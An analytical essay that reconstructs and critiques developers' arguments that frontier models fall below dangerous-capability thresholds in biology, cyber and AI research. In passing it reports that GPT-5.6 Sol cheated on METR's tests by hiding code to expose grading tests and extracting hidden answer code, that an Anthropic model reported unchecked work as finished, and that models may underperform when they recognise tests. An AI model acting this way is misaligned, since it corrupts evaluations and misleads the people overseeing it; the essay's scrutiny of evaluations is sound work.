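Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, suggest asking what a developer claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. For an inability argument, the comparison takes six steps:

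1. Copy out the conclusion and the capability threshold word for word, and check that they concern the same people, the same harm and the same kind of help.
2. List the evidence. For each test, note which version of the model took it, with what tools, how it scored and how people score.
3. Write down the side-claims that would connect the evidence to the conclusion.
4. Mark each premise as evidenced (the card has a result that bears on it), asserted (the developer states it without support) or missing (the argument needs it, but the developer does not state it).
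5. Find the premise that carries the most weight, by asking what would be left of the case for safety if each one were false.
6. Ask what result would have led to the opposite verdict, and whether the developer committed to that before testing.

In step 3, the reader should choose the most defensible premises that would make the conclusion follow, because refuting a careless version of the argument doesn't show whether the determination is sound.

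### What OpenAI concluded about o1-preview

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early model that reasons at length before answering. The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) rated its risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons as Medium. The levels at that time were Low, Medium, High and Critical, and OpenAI's policy allowed it to release only models rated Medium or below once their safeguards were in place.

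The conclusion was that the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat but did not enable non-experts to create one, because creating one requires "hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace".

Under the 2023 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reached the High threshold if it gave meaningfully better assistance that enabled anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, to create a CBRN threat. The conclusion covers only one of the four kinds of weapon in that threshold. OpenAI's reason is also about whether a model can replace a person's skills, while the threshold is about the help a model gives to a person.

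### The evidence in the card

The evidence about experts is fairly direct. OpenAI had 44 biology experts compare the models' answers with some of the best answers experts had written using the internet. They judged o1-preview's answer more accurate in 72% of comparisons and easier to carry out in a laboratory in 74%. Six experts also used the model for a week, and all found it significantly more useful than the internet alone.

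OpenAI reported no comparable test of o1-preview with non-experts, though it had run one for its previous model. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that the company randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions with the internet or with GPT-4o. The closest substitutes for o1-preview were three multiple-choice tests of laboratory knowledge, which the model took by itself.

### The argument in numbered premises

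With the missing steps filled in, the argument about non-experts looks like this:

| Premise | Status |
|---|---|
| 1. If a model cannot enable people with basic training to create a biological threat, it cannot enable them to create a chemical, radiological or nuclear one. | Asserted. OpenAI focused on biology because it considered the barriers to entry lowest there. |
| 2. Every way of creating a biological threat includes work that takes hands-on laboratory skill. | Asserted |
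| 3. People with basic training lack this skill and cannot get it from somebody else, for instance by hiring a technician. | Missing |
| 4. The model cannot coach these people well enough for them to do the work. | Asserted. The three multiple-choice tests are the closest thing to evidence. |
| 5. The tests brought out the help that a novice could get from the released model. | Partly evidenced. OpenAI tried custom training, scaffolding and prompting, but mostly tested a near-final version. |
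| 6. Better tools will not change this while the model is in use. | Missing |
| Conclusion: o1-preview does not enable people with basic training to create a CBRN threat. | |

The argument needs all six premises, but premise 4, about coaching, matters most. Premises 1 to 3 are about weapons and people, and would be just as true if the model were far more capable. OpenAI's results with experts had also ruled out the simpler argument that the model doesn't know enough to be dangerous. The only obstacle left in the card was laboratory work, which is an obstacle only if the model can't coach a beginner through it.

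OpenAI's wording makes this premise look safer than it is. In one sense, a language model can never replace laboratory skills, because it has no hands. But that would be true of every later chatbot, however good, and no test result could count against it. It also doesn't show whether the model reaches the threshold. A driving instructor doesn't replace the learner's hands either, yet most people learn to drive from an instructor. The premise supports the conclusion only if it means that the model is a poor instructor, and that claim needs evidence.

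OpenAI said that it has "indicators" that link test results to risk levels, and that an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews them and decides the level. It did not publish the biology scores at which the group would have considered changing the verdict to High.

### Righetti's critique

In October 2024, the researcher Luca Righetti argued that the three tests did not clearly establish OpenAI's claim. For each test, he asked whether it was clearly easier than helping a novice in a laboratory and whether the model clearly failed it. A test supports the inability claim only if both answers are yes.

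OpenAI gave no expert scores for any of the three tests. Righetti found expert scores for two of them in the work of FutureHouse, which created ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios. The o1-preview ranges below cover near-final versions with and without safety training.

| Test | What it measures | o1-preview | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, 108 questions | Finding out what is wrong with a set of laboratory instructions | 73% to 75%; final version 81% | About 79%, with internet search |
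| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Details that only people in the field, or people who have done the work, tend to know | 67% to 69% | Not published in 2024 |
| Cloning Scenarios, 33 questions | Planning experiments that copy and join pieces of DNA | 36% to 39% | About 60%, with specialist software |

ProtocolQA is probably easier than giving real help in a laboratory, so Righetti thought that if the model had clearly failed the test, this would have been solid evidence for OpenAI's claim of inability. But the final model did about as well as experts.

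Nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether o1-preview's 69% on the tacit knowledge test was good. Righetti pointed out that other difficult multiple-choice tests contain many questions with disputed or wrong answers, so 69% might already have matched experts. OpenAI published expert scores a year later in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*. The experts' most common answer is right 80% of the time, while an 80th-percentile expert scores 63%. If the test had not changed, o1-preview did better than a strong individual expert but worse than the experts' most common answers.

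The same test also failed to separate o1-preview from GPT-4o, which OpenAI rated Low for CBRN. The *GPT-4o System Card* reports a score of 69% for GPT-4o, using a slightly different way of combining repeated answers. OpenAI must therefore have based o1-preview's higher rating on something other than this test.

Cloning Scenarios is the only one of the three with a clear gap between the model and experts. With 13 of 33 answers correct, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 25% to 56%, just short of the experts' 60%. Righetti gave several reasons why the gap might close:

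- The experts had specialist DNA software and typically took 10 to 60 minutes over a question. The model had to answer in one go without the software.
- A novice could split a problem into parts and work through them with the model. In OpenAI's earlier trial, novices went from 20–30% with the internet to 50–70% with GPT-4o, although GPT-4o by itself may have scored close to 0% on similar questions.
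- Some older models from other companies had scored higher than o1-preview, one of them about 50%, which suggests that OpenAI hadn't got the best out of its own.

Righetti himself reported some evidence against his view on the software. The US AI Safety Institute gave o1-preview and other models a set of tools that included DNA software, and found no clear effect on this test. Righetti thought a better setup might still work.

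Even if the gap is real, it may not matter much. FutureHouse designed the test to find out whether AI can assist professional biologists. Some threats also involve no cloning, so a novice pursuing one of them would not need the missing skill.

Righetti couldn't tell whether o1-preview met OpenAI's definition of High, and he doubted that OpenAI could tell either, but he did not conclude that the model was dangerous. He also credited the company with publishing enough for him to check, something other developers often had not done.

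### The best reply for OpenAI

OpenAI's best evidence for the coaching premise is elsewhere in the card, among the mistakes that scientists noticed. The six experts told OpenAI that the model often invented citations and struggled with the details of very long protocols. External scientists found that the model left out warnings about explosive hazards and suggested unsuitable ways of containing chemicals. An expert can spot errors like these and work around them, while a beginner might not. That would explain how the same model could help experts and still fail novices. OpenAI did not make this argument, but it could have made it from these results, and it is stronger than any argument based on the multiple-choice scores.

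It is still incomplete because nobody measured how often the mistakes would stop a beginner, or whether asking the model to check its own answer would remove them.

OpenAI called ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios an "early indicator" and was developing full laboratory evaluations with Los Alamos National Laboratory, so it could also reply that it never presented the tests as conclusive. This is a fair defence of the tests, but it doesn't justify the conclusion, which OpenAI stated without qualification and before it had any laboratory results.

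The card also contains evidence against the elicitation premise. METR tested o1-preview's ability to work autonomously and could not confidently put an upper limit on it. A little work on the scaffolding raised performance substantially, and only a small proportion of the remaining failures seemed to reflect fundamental limits of the model. METR tested different skills, but if the model was so easy to underestimate at computer tasks, there is little reason to assume it was fully elicited in biology.

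The conclusion may well still have been true. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no significant increase in novices' success even with the stronger models of mid-2025, though it was too small to settle the matter. OpenAI could not have known that result in 2024, and a reconstruction can only show how well the evidence published at the time supports the conclusion.

### What OpenAI did next

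OpenAI's later biology tests addressed some of these criticisms. Wallace and colleagues describe a version of ProtocolQA in which the model writes its own answers, and they compare its score with an expert score of 54% (the 80th percentile). Their troubleshooting questions on unpublished protocols cover physical steps, such as how to prepare a tissue sample. These tests come closer to measuring whether a model can coach somebody.

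By spring 2025, OpenAI considered its models to be "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In July 2025, it took the precaution of treating ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and carry out tasks, as High in biology and chemistry. ChatGPT agent was a newer and more capable system than o1-preview, and OpenAI had reworded the threshold in the meantime, so this doesn't show that the verdict on o1-preview was wrong.

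The ChatGPT agent decision confirms which reading of the 2024 reason matters. Like o1-preview, ChatGPT agent could not physically handle a pipette. If that inability had been enough to keep a model below High, OpenAI would have had no reason for precaution ten months later.

### How common the problem is

Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, found similar problems in reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. His main complaint was that the companies rarely explain why their results, which often look like strong performance, indicate safety. OpenAI reported four biology tests for o3. One was nearly saturated, and o3 matched or beat experts on the other three, yet OpenAI did not explain why it thought the model was still below High. Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests without comparing them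 with human scores. Anthropic stressed that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4, which doesn't show that Sonnet 4 lacked the dangerous capability.

Stein-Perlman found the same gap in reports on hacking. OpenAI ruled out dangerous cyber capabilities on the grounds that its models did not succeed sufficiently at professional-level capture-the-flag exercises. Its Deep Research system solved 70% of them, and OpenAI did not say what score would have been sufficient.

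Stein-Perlman also thought that companies were eliciting too little of their models' capabilities. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research, then recalculated it as about 0.72 by allowing the model several attempts. He calls his examples of poor elicitation cherry-picked, because the companies publish too little for a systematic comparison, so the examples show that large errors happen but can't be used to estimate how often.

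#### STREAM

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) turned this kind of criticism into a reporting standard. Righetti co-wrote the standard, which builds on his earlier checklist for analysing CBRN tests. The standard has 28 criteria for reports of chemical and biological benchmarks, covering the threat, test construction, elicitation, performance, baselines and interpretation. A report gets a full point, half a point or nothing for each criterion.

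Several of the criteria require a developer to publish what a reader would otherwise have to reconstruct. The developer should explain which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" the capability, how much each test contributed to the conclusion, and what evidence would have overturned it. For full marks, the developer must also state whether it registered in advance what evidence would overturn the conclusion, either publicly or with a credible outside body.

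In one of McCaslin and colleagues' invented examples, a developer decides beforehand that a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, will count as strong evidence against expert-level troubleshooting ability. A higher score will count as weak evidence for the ability and lead to more tests. If OpenAI had published a rule like this for ProtocolQA, readers would have known at once that a score of 81% could not support the company's conclusion.

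In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria in their summary, 16 were each met at least partly by one or more of the reports. No report met the other seven, which include giving an example question, describing the elicitation in full, and stating concretely what would have falsified the conclusion.

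The omissions can change how a result looks. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google DeepMind's chart for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the chart showed that the model beat experts on three of the six tests and possibly equaled them on the rest, though the experts had taken a harder version of one test. In OpenAI's report on o3, both o3 and the older o1 scored 59% on a virology test in which they picked one answer per question. When the test's creators required every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format had hidden an improvement.

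Reed and colleagues concede that they looked at only three reports from a few months of 2025, and that others might score them differently. They also applied a standard they had helped write, though they sent their assessments to the companies for comment. They accept that some omissions have good reasons, such as keeping attackers from learning elicitation methods. In those cases, they suggest that an independent body should see the details and vouch for them publicly. This only reassures readers who can judge the independent body, and *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports leave out the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and the access they had to the model.

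STREAM assesses only how well a test is reported, so a developer could get full marks for a clear account of a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the score to judge whether a model is safe. A high score means that a reader can reconstruct the determination without guessing.

#### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) looks at companies' practices as a whole. Seven experts graded nine companies on evidence up to June 3, 2026. For risk assessment, they considered companies' dangerous capability tests, elicitation, trials with people, independent review, outside testing before release, and rewards for finding flaws. Nobody got more than a C+:

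| Company | Grade for risk assessment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | C+ |
| Meta | D+ |
| xAI | D− |
| Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral | F |

OpenAI came first in this category because it ran a broad set of tests and worked with outside testers. But broad testing doesn't supply the missing premises. The Future of Life Institute also found that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds. It recommends that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta make theirs measurable, and that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

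The grades are averages of the reviewers' overall judgements, and each reviewer chose how much weight to give each indicator. They are a reasonable guide to which companies publish enough evidence to examine, but not to whether a particular determination follows from its evidence. A company with a C+ may have argued well about one threshold and badly about another.

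## What developers and evaluators argued in 2025 and 2026

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2, the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. (Both names refer to one model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards for general release, while Mythos 5 goes to vetted partners without some of them.) Yet Anthropic also thought that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The card listed the strongest evidence against the verdict next to the evidence for it, as critics of earlier reports had asked.

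### Helping a weapons team or replacing its specialist

Both statements can be true because of how Anthropic defines CB-2. A model reaches the threshold if it lets a well-resourced team do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists. A model that only made an expert team faster and more likely to succeed would stay below it, and Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 probably does both. This wording took effect two weeks before the card came out. Mythos 5 would have been much harder to clear under the previous wording, which covered help to expert-backed teams.

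Written out, the argument that Mythos 5 cannot replace the specialist needs four premises:

1. Anyone developing a novel weapon needs original ideas and strategic judgement that only a few specialists have.
2. Mythos 5 lacks both.
3. A well-resourced team without the specialist cannot make up for what the model lacks.
4. Better prompts and tools would not bring these abilities out of the model.

Anthropic's evidence is mainly about premise 2. Experts who worked with the model found that it recombined published knowledge but rarely produced anything they considered new. The model also went ahead with plans after detecting flaws in them. In one trial, five teams of three used the model to construct catastrophic scenarios, and every plan had critical gaps.

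Premise 3 is harder to defend, and Anthropic's strongest counter-evidence bears on it. Six pairs, each made up of a biologist with a PhD and an expert in using language models, had 16 hours with Mythos 5 to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease, two of them world-leading, and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on scientific quality and feasibility. Graders thought the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

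Anthropic took this as a sign that the model could stand in for a specialist on at least some tasks. But the exercise was small. Even if specialist knowledge made no difference, at least two generalist pairs would outperform every specialist pair one time in five, so the result is compatible with no difference or with a modest advantage for either side. The exercise also had no group working without the model, which would have shown how far ahead specialists normally are.

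On premise 4, Anthropic expected that better prompting and tools could fix some weaknesses, such as invented citations and forgotten constraints, but it did not include the two disqualifying weaknesses among these. However, the chemists who tested the model reported that it struggled to go beyond the published literature "without specialized prompting", which suggests that the right prompts might help with originality too.

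Anthropic also discounted its results because getting the best out of a model takes scientific expertise, skill with language models and repeated attempts. This is a good reason to doubt that an amateur could match the results, but it has little force for CB-2, where the actor is a team that can hire people with those skills. Another limitation Anthropic lists is that it cannot check in a laboratory whether the model's designs would work. This leaves open whether the model is capable, so it should not count towards inability.

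The conclusion is weaker than an inability claim needs to be. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 does not substitute for "most forms of world-class human expertise" and that substitution may now be possible in a few areas. A state programme that already employs four of the five specialists it needs would have to use the model to replace only the fifth. Anthropic's judgment rules this out only if the model falls short in that specialist's field. The words "end-to-end" in the definition of CB-2 describe what the team accomplishes with the model, not how much of the work the model does, so they would not support a reply that CB-2 requires the model to replace specialists throughout development.

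### Opposite defaults for CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic also treats Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, its threshold for helping people with basic technical backgrounds make known weapons. The evidence for this was also mixed. Mythos 5 scored 56% on virology questions with images, on which experts average 22.1%. On the test of evading DNA suppliers' screening, it succeeded for 2 of 10 targets, which was below the lower of Anthropic's two levels of concern.

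The verdicts differ partly because the thresholds do, and partly because Anthropic handled uncertainty in opposite ways. It wrote that it would classify the model as CB-1 by default "without compelling evidence to the contrary". For CB-2, it placed the model "near the border" and counted it as below. If Anthropic had applied the CB-1 default to both thresholds, it would probably have had to treat Mythos 5 as having reached CB-2 too. It described the CB-2 judgement as much less clear than for earlier models, which makes it hard to call the evidence against CB-2 compelling.

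The practical difference is smaller than the labels suggest, because Anthropic gave Fable 5 new filters against advanced biology research anyway. But it estimated that a sophisticated, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of accessing the unprotected capabilities if it made a determined attempt, for example by stealing the weights. Theft would add no risk if the model were unable to help such a state. The case for release therefore depends partly on security and on Anthropic's judgement that such states are not prioritising an attempt.

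Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives a fuller argument for a different threat, misalignment, in eight numbered claims. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the seventh is that its threat modelling is sufficient. A similar list for CB-2 would have shown readers where premise 3 belonged and whether anything supported it.

### Passing the verdict on to later models

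Mythos 5 was more capable than any model Anthropic had assessed before, so the company had to test it against the thresholds directly. For the next few models, it could argue by comparison with models it had already assessed.

In July 2026, Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5 to be comparable to Mythos 5 at AI research and below the threshold for automating it. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, observed that Anthropic had handled the other thresholds the same way. He thought this made sense for models of similar ability, provided someone had confirmed that Opus 5's lower price and higher speed did not change the answer. That condition matters because an inability claim holds only for a given budget. At half the price, the same budget pays for twice as many attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, going from 100 attempts to 200 raises the chance of at least one success from about 63%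 to about 87%.

Mowshowitz also asked why Fable 5 needed its strict biology filters if Opus 5 did not. Anthropic had placed both models on the same side of the CB-2 threshold, so its choice of safeguards must have depended on a finer distinction than whether a model crossed it.

In September, Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 was also below CB-2. Three weeks later it released Opus 5.5, which it argued differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in its chemical and biological evaluations and had not improved on "several of the weaknesses" that Anthropic considered disqualifying in the earlier model.

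This is the transfer argument applied to bottlenecks. Opus 5.5 could be better than Mythos 5.1 in many ways and still be unable to replace a specialist, as long as it kept one weakness that would stop a team on every route. Having "several" weaknesses is enough only if they include that one. The doubt about the verdict on Mythos 5.1 also carries over to Opus 5.5. To use invented figures, if Anthropic were 80% confident in the first verdict and 90% confident that it would still hold after the changes in Opus 5.5, the comparison would support only 72% confidence. The verdict on Opus 5.5 can't be more certain than the one on Mythos 5.1 unless new evidence supports it. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

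### No sustained doubling of research speed

A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons probably related to automation. Anthropic tests for the second condition by checking whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. It found neither the ability to replace its researchers nor such a doubling with Mythos 5 in June or Opus 5.5 in September.

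Anthropic used to support such verdicts with difficult research tasks that a model below the threshold should fail. Mythos 5 beat the top human thresholds on all but one of them, and Anthropic no longer relies on them. One task, which measured how much a model could speed up the training of a small language model, was also faulty because its runs had used different types of processor. On fixed hardware, Claude Mythos Preview's speedup rose from 42 times to 61 times. Both figures were far above the task's threshold, so the verdict did not change. For a model that scored just under a threshold, an underestimate of that size could have produced a false claim of inability.

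Anthropic's main evidence that its model could not replace its entire research staff is the staff's own experience with the model. It drew on 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version, and it published examples of mistakes that a competent researcher would not make. In 41 of the uses (about 5%), the model stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as finished or checked when it wasn't. Anthropic used Claude to find and sort the mistakes, and it gave no comparable rates for human staff. The evidence still fits the claim fairly well, because replacing the entire staff is so demanding that a few persistent weaknesses are enough to show that a model falls short.

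The claim about speed depends more on interpretation. Anthropic combines many benchmark results into a single capability index, on which Mythos 5 scored 161.3 and the best version of Mythos Preview, from April, scored 158.9. Mythos Preview was above the earlier trend line, and Mythos 5 was above it by a similar amount. Anthropic interprets this as a single jump followed by progress at roughly the old rate.

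The index may not be precise enough to show whether the pace doubled. If a gain of 2.4 points is normal for the time between the two models, a doubled pace would have put Mythos 5 at about 163.7. The 95% interval around its score runs from 157.3 to 165.4, which includes the scores expected at either pace. Errors that affect both models' scores alike would partly cancel out, but Anthropic did not publish an interval for the difference.

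Researchers built Mythos 5 with the help of earlier models, so its position on the trend line is evidence about how those models affected research. Any acceleration that Mythos 5 itself causes will show up in later models. In its evaluation of Opus 5.5, METR (2026) asked separately whether AI had already dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research while the company was developing the model, and whether using the model would do so now.

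"Attributable to AI" implies a comparison with a world in which Anthropic's researchers had no AI help. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its usual rate because the remaining problems were harder, and AI brought it back to normal. The index would show a straight line even though AI had doubled the pace. To infer from a steady trend that AI has not doubled the pace, Anthropic must assume that progress without AI would not have slowed much. Its internal measures of acceleration might help to establish this, but it keeps many of them private for competitive reasons.

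Anthropic has also reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research work. This figure is compatible with the claim that AI has not doubled the pace of research, but also with a doubling, depending on how much Claude helps with the other 74%. Suppose the 26% is measured in the time people would have needed, Claude does that work instantly, and everything else takes as long as before. Research then takes 74% of the time it used to, a speed-up of 1/0.74, or about 1.35 times. If Claude also makes people 1.5 times as fast at the work they still lead, the overall speed-up is 1.5/0.74, or just over 2 times.

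Anthropic described METR's outside testing of Mythos 5 and Opus 5.5 as consistent with its own verdict on each model, but METR's support was limited. METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's capabilities. It concluded that the model was "likely unable to fully and reliably automate R&D" for frontier projects lasting several weeks. It based this on progress that looked roughly on trend and on a little extra information from Anthropic that supported the same conclusion. For Opus 5.5, METR had ten business days of access and five tasks, and it stated that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic could review and edit METR's text before METR signed off on the final version.

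### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Seventeen days after Anthropic published the Mythos 5 card, METR (2026) reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had tried to measure the model's time horizon, but the model cheated more often than any public model it had evaluated with its usual software. In one case, the model hid code in an intermediate submission to reveal the tests that METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR calculated the result in three ways:

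| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The top of the second interval is about five and a half years of full-time work.

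A model's measured success rate can depend heavily on how testers score cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, fails three honestly and cheats on five. Its success rate is 20% if the cheating counts as failure, 40% if testers discard those attempts, and 70% if it counts as success. Discarding the attempts also leaves only five results. When METR discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating attempts, it had no data left on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

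METR's standard method can't provide an upper limit here, because a model that cheated on a task might have solved it honestly. Counting cheating as success is more cautious, but it gives a figure far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR thinks prompts and the wording of instructions can affect how often models cheat, so testers could try to recover some of the missing data by rerunning the tasks on which models cheated with different instructions.

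Whether to count cheating as failure also depends on the harm being assessed. If the question is whether a model can do honest research, there is reason to count it as failure, because a model that steals the answer has discovered nothing. In the cyber example, extracting hidden source code is close to the skill being tested, so counting such attempts as failures would mean using evidence of hacking ability to argue that the model lacks it.

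Despite this, METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. None of the three time horizons supports that judgement. METR based it on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. From these it inferred that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research.

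The inference has the form of a transfer argument without a named reference model. Besides the claim that GPT-5.6 Sol is close to the best existing models, it needs the premises that those models cannot fully automate AI research and that the remaining difference is too small to matter. METR left both unstated. One of the best existing models was Mythos 5. METR had just been unable to put an upper bound on that model's capabilities, and had also relied on the trend when judging it. If the trend is misleading, METR could be wrong about both models.

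Trends sometimes break, as Anthropic's did with Mythos Preview only two months earlier. The 11.3-hour reading would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, while the 270-hour reading would put it far ahead. Ruling out a jump therefore depends mostly on OpenAI's benchmark scores. METR evaluated the model under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval of the post, and it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally block conclusions based on non-public information. METR adds that it changed no conclusions after OpenAI's review, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

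The judgement was still reasonable, because full automation of AI research is a demanding standard and Anthropic's daily experience with Mythos 5 is fairly direct evidence that a leading model of that month fell short of it. METR could have strengthened its case by citing that experience to support the premise about existing models.

A year earlier, METR had been able to rely more on its measurements. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI reviewer read GPT-5's reasoning, caught many cases of cheating, and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that neither the measured capabilities nor the monitoring results were misleading. METR warned that this approach would need considerable work as models improved. With GPT-5.6 Sol, METR still had access to the model's reasoning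 and to answers from OpenAI, but it no longer had a usable measurement for them to support.

### "Not shown to have" and "not ruled out"

In August 2026, OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. That meant giving up the inability argument, because a developer that can't rule out a capability can't claim that the model lacks it. In *Path to Astra*, a post that ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) dates to September 1, OpenAI placed the model at the Critical level despite the remaining doubt.

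Anthropic wrote later that month that it saw "no indication" that Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive cyber capabilities. That statement and OpenAI's August statement could both be true of the same model. If tests neither demonstrate a capability nor exclude it, one developer can truthfully report no indication of it and another that it can't rule it out. The verdict then depends on whether the burden of proof is to demonstrate the capability or to exclude it.

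Suppose a developer considers two possible mistakes, releasing a dangerous model as safe, at cost M, and restricting a safe model as dangerous, at cost F. If p is the probability that the model has reached the threshold, the developer should treat it as dangerous when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, or in other words when

p > F / (F + M).

The cut-off is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, and 5% if missing a danger is 19 times as bad as imposing a needless restriction.

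In the cyber example, non-experts with the model solve 28% of the exercises, with an interval from 19% to 37%, and the apprentices' mark is 35%. If the mark is exact and chance variation is the only source of error, there is roughly a 6% chance that the true score is above 35%. A developer that treats the threshold as reached when this chance exceeds 5% would treat the model as having reached it, while a developer with a 50% cut-off would announce that the model is below it.

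The burden of proof also changes what a developer gains from testing. Suppose a model counts as below the threshold until it is shown to be above it with 95% confidence. A model that solves 10 out of 20 exercises has an interval from roughly 28% to 72%, which includes 35%, so it passes despite scoring well above the apprentices. Because it already passes, testing it on more exercises could only hurt the developer. Under the opposite rule, the developer has to treat the model as dangerous after a small or badly run test, and so gains from testing carefully. In the cyber example, making 160 attempts instead of 100 with the same score would reduce the 6% to about 2%, which is below the stricter cut-off.

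Requiring developers to show that a model is safe also has a drawback. As models get better at recognising tests and underperforming in them, their failures become weaker evidence of inability, so developers will be unable to rule out more and more capabilities, including some that the models lack. It is especially hard to show whether a model has reached OpenAI's Critical threshold, because the threshold concerns attacks on many hardened, critical systems, and nobody can try those attacks for real.

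A reader of a precautionary verdict should therefore check whether the developer observed the capability or only failed to rule it out, because further testing could reverse the second kind of verdict but probably not the first. The same check is useful for AI research, where the interval around METR's later estimate of Anthropic's speed-up is too wide to show or rule out a doubling. That estimate also concerned the overall pace, not the part due to AI.

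Once a developer treats a capability as present, it has to base its argument for release on safeguards. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.6, citing safety training, classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity while it answers, and systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations. It also noted that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps. Inability arguments can rely on the same fact, but in a safeguards argument the developer has to show that it would interrupt one of the steps, rather than that the model cannot help with one.

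The table compares the determinations. Its last column shows which way the developer or evaluator decided when the evidence left room for doubt.

| Determination | Main evidence | Premise that matters most | Left open | In doubt, treated as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2026: Mythos 5 is below CB-2 | Weak original ideas and strategic judgement; critical gaps in all five teams' plans | A well-resourced team cannot make up for these weaknesses | Whether replacing specialists in a few areas is enough to reach CB-2 | Below |
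| Anthropic, September 2026: Opus 5.5 is below CB-2 | Modest differences from Mythos 5.1; several weaknesses not improved | The verdict on Mythos 5.1 was right | Whether the remaining weaknesses would block every route | Below |
| Anthropic, June and September 2026: AI has not doubled the pace of its research | A steady capability trend, internal measures and staff experience | Progress without AI would not have slowed much | How much Claude speeds up the work it does not lead | Below |
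| METR, June 2026: GPT-5.6 Sol would not fully automate AI research | Benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, not the three time horizons | The best existing models cannot do it either | Which models it was compared with | Below |
| OpenAI, August to September 2026: GPT-6 Astra goes from "cannot rule out" to Critical in cybersecurity | Failure to rule the capability out, in August | Unresolved doubt counts against the model | How much doubt is enough | Reached |
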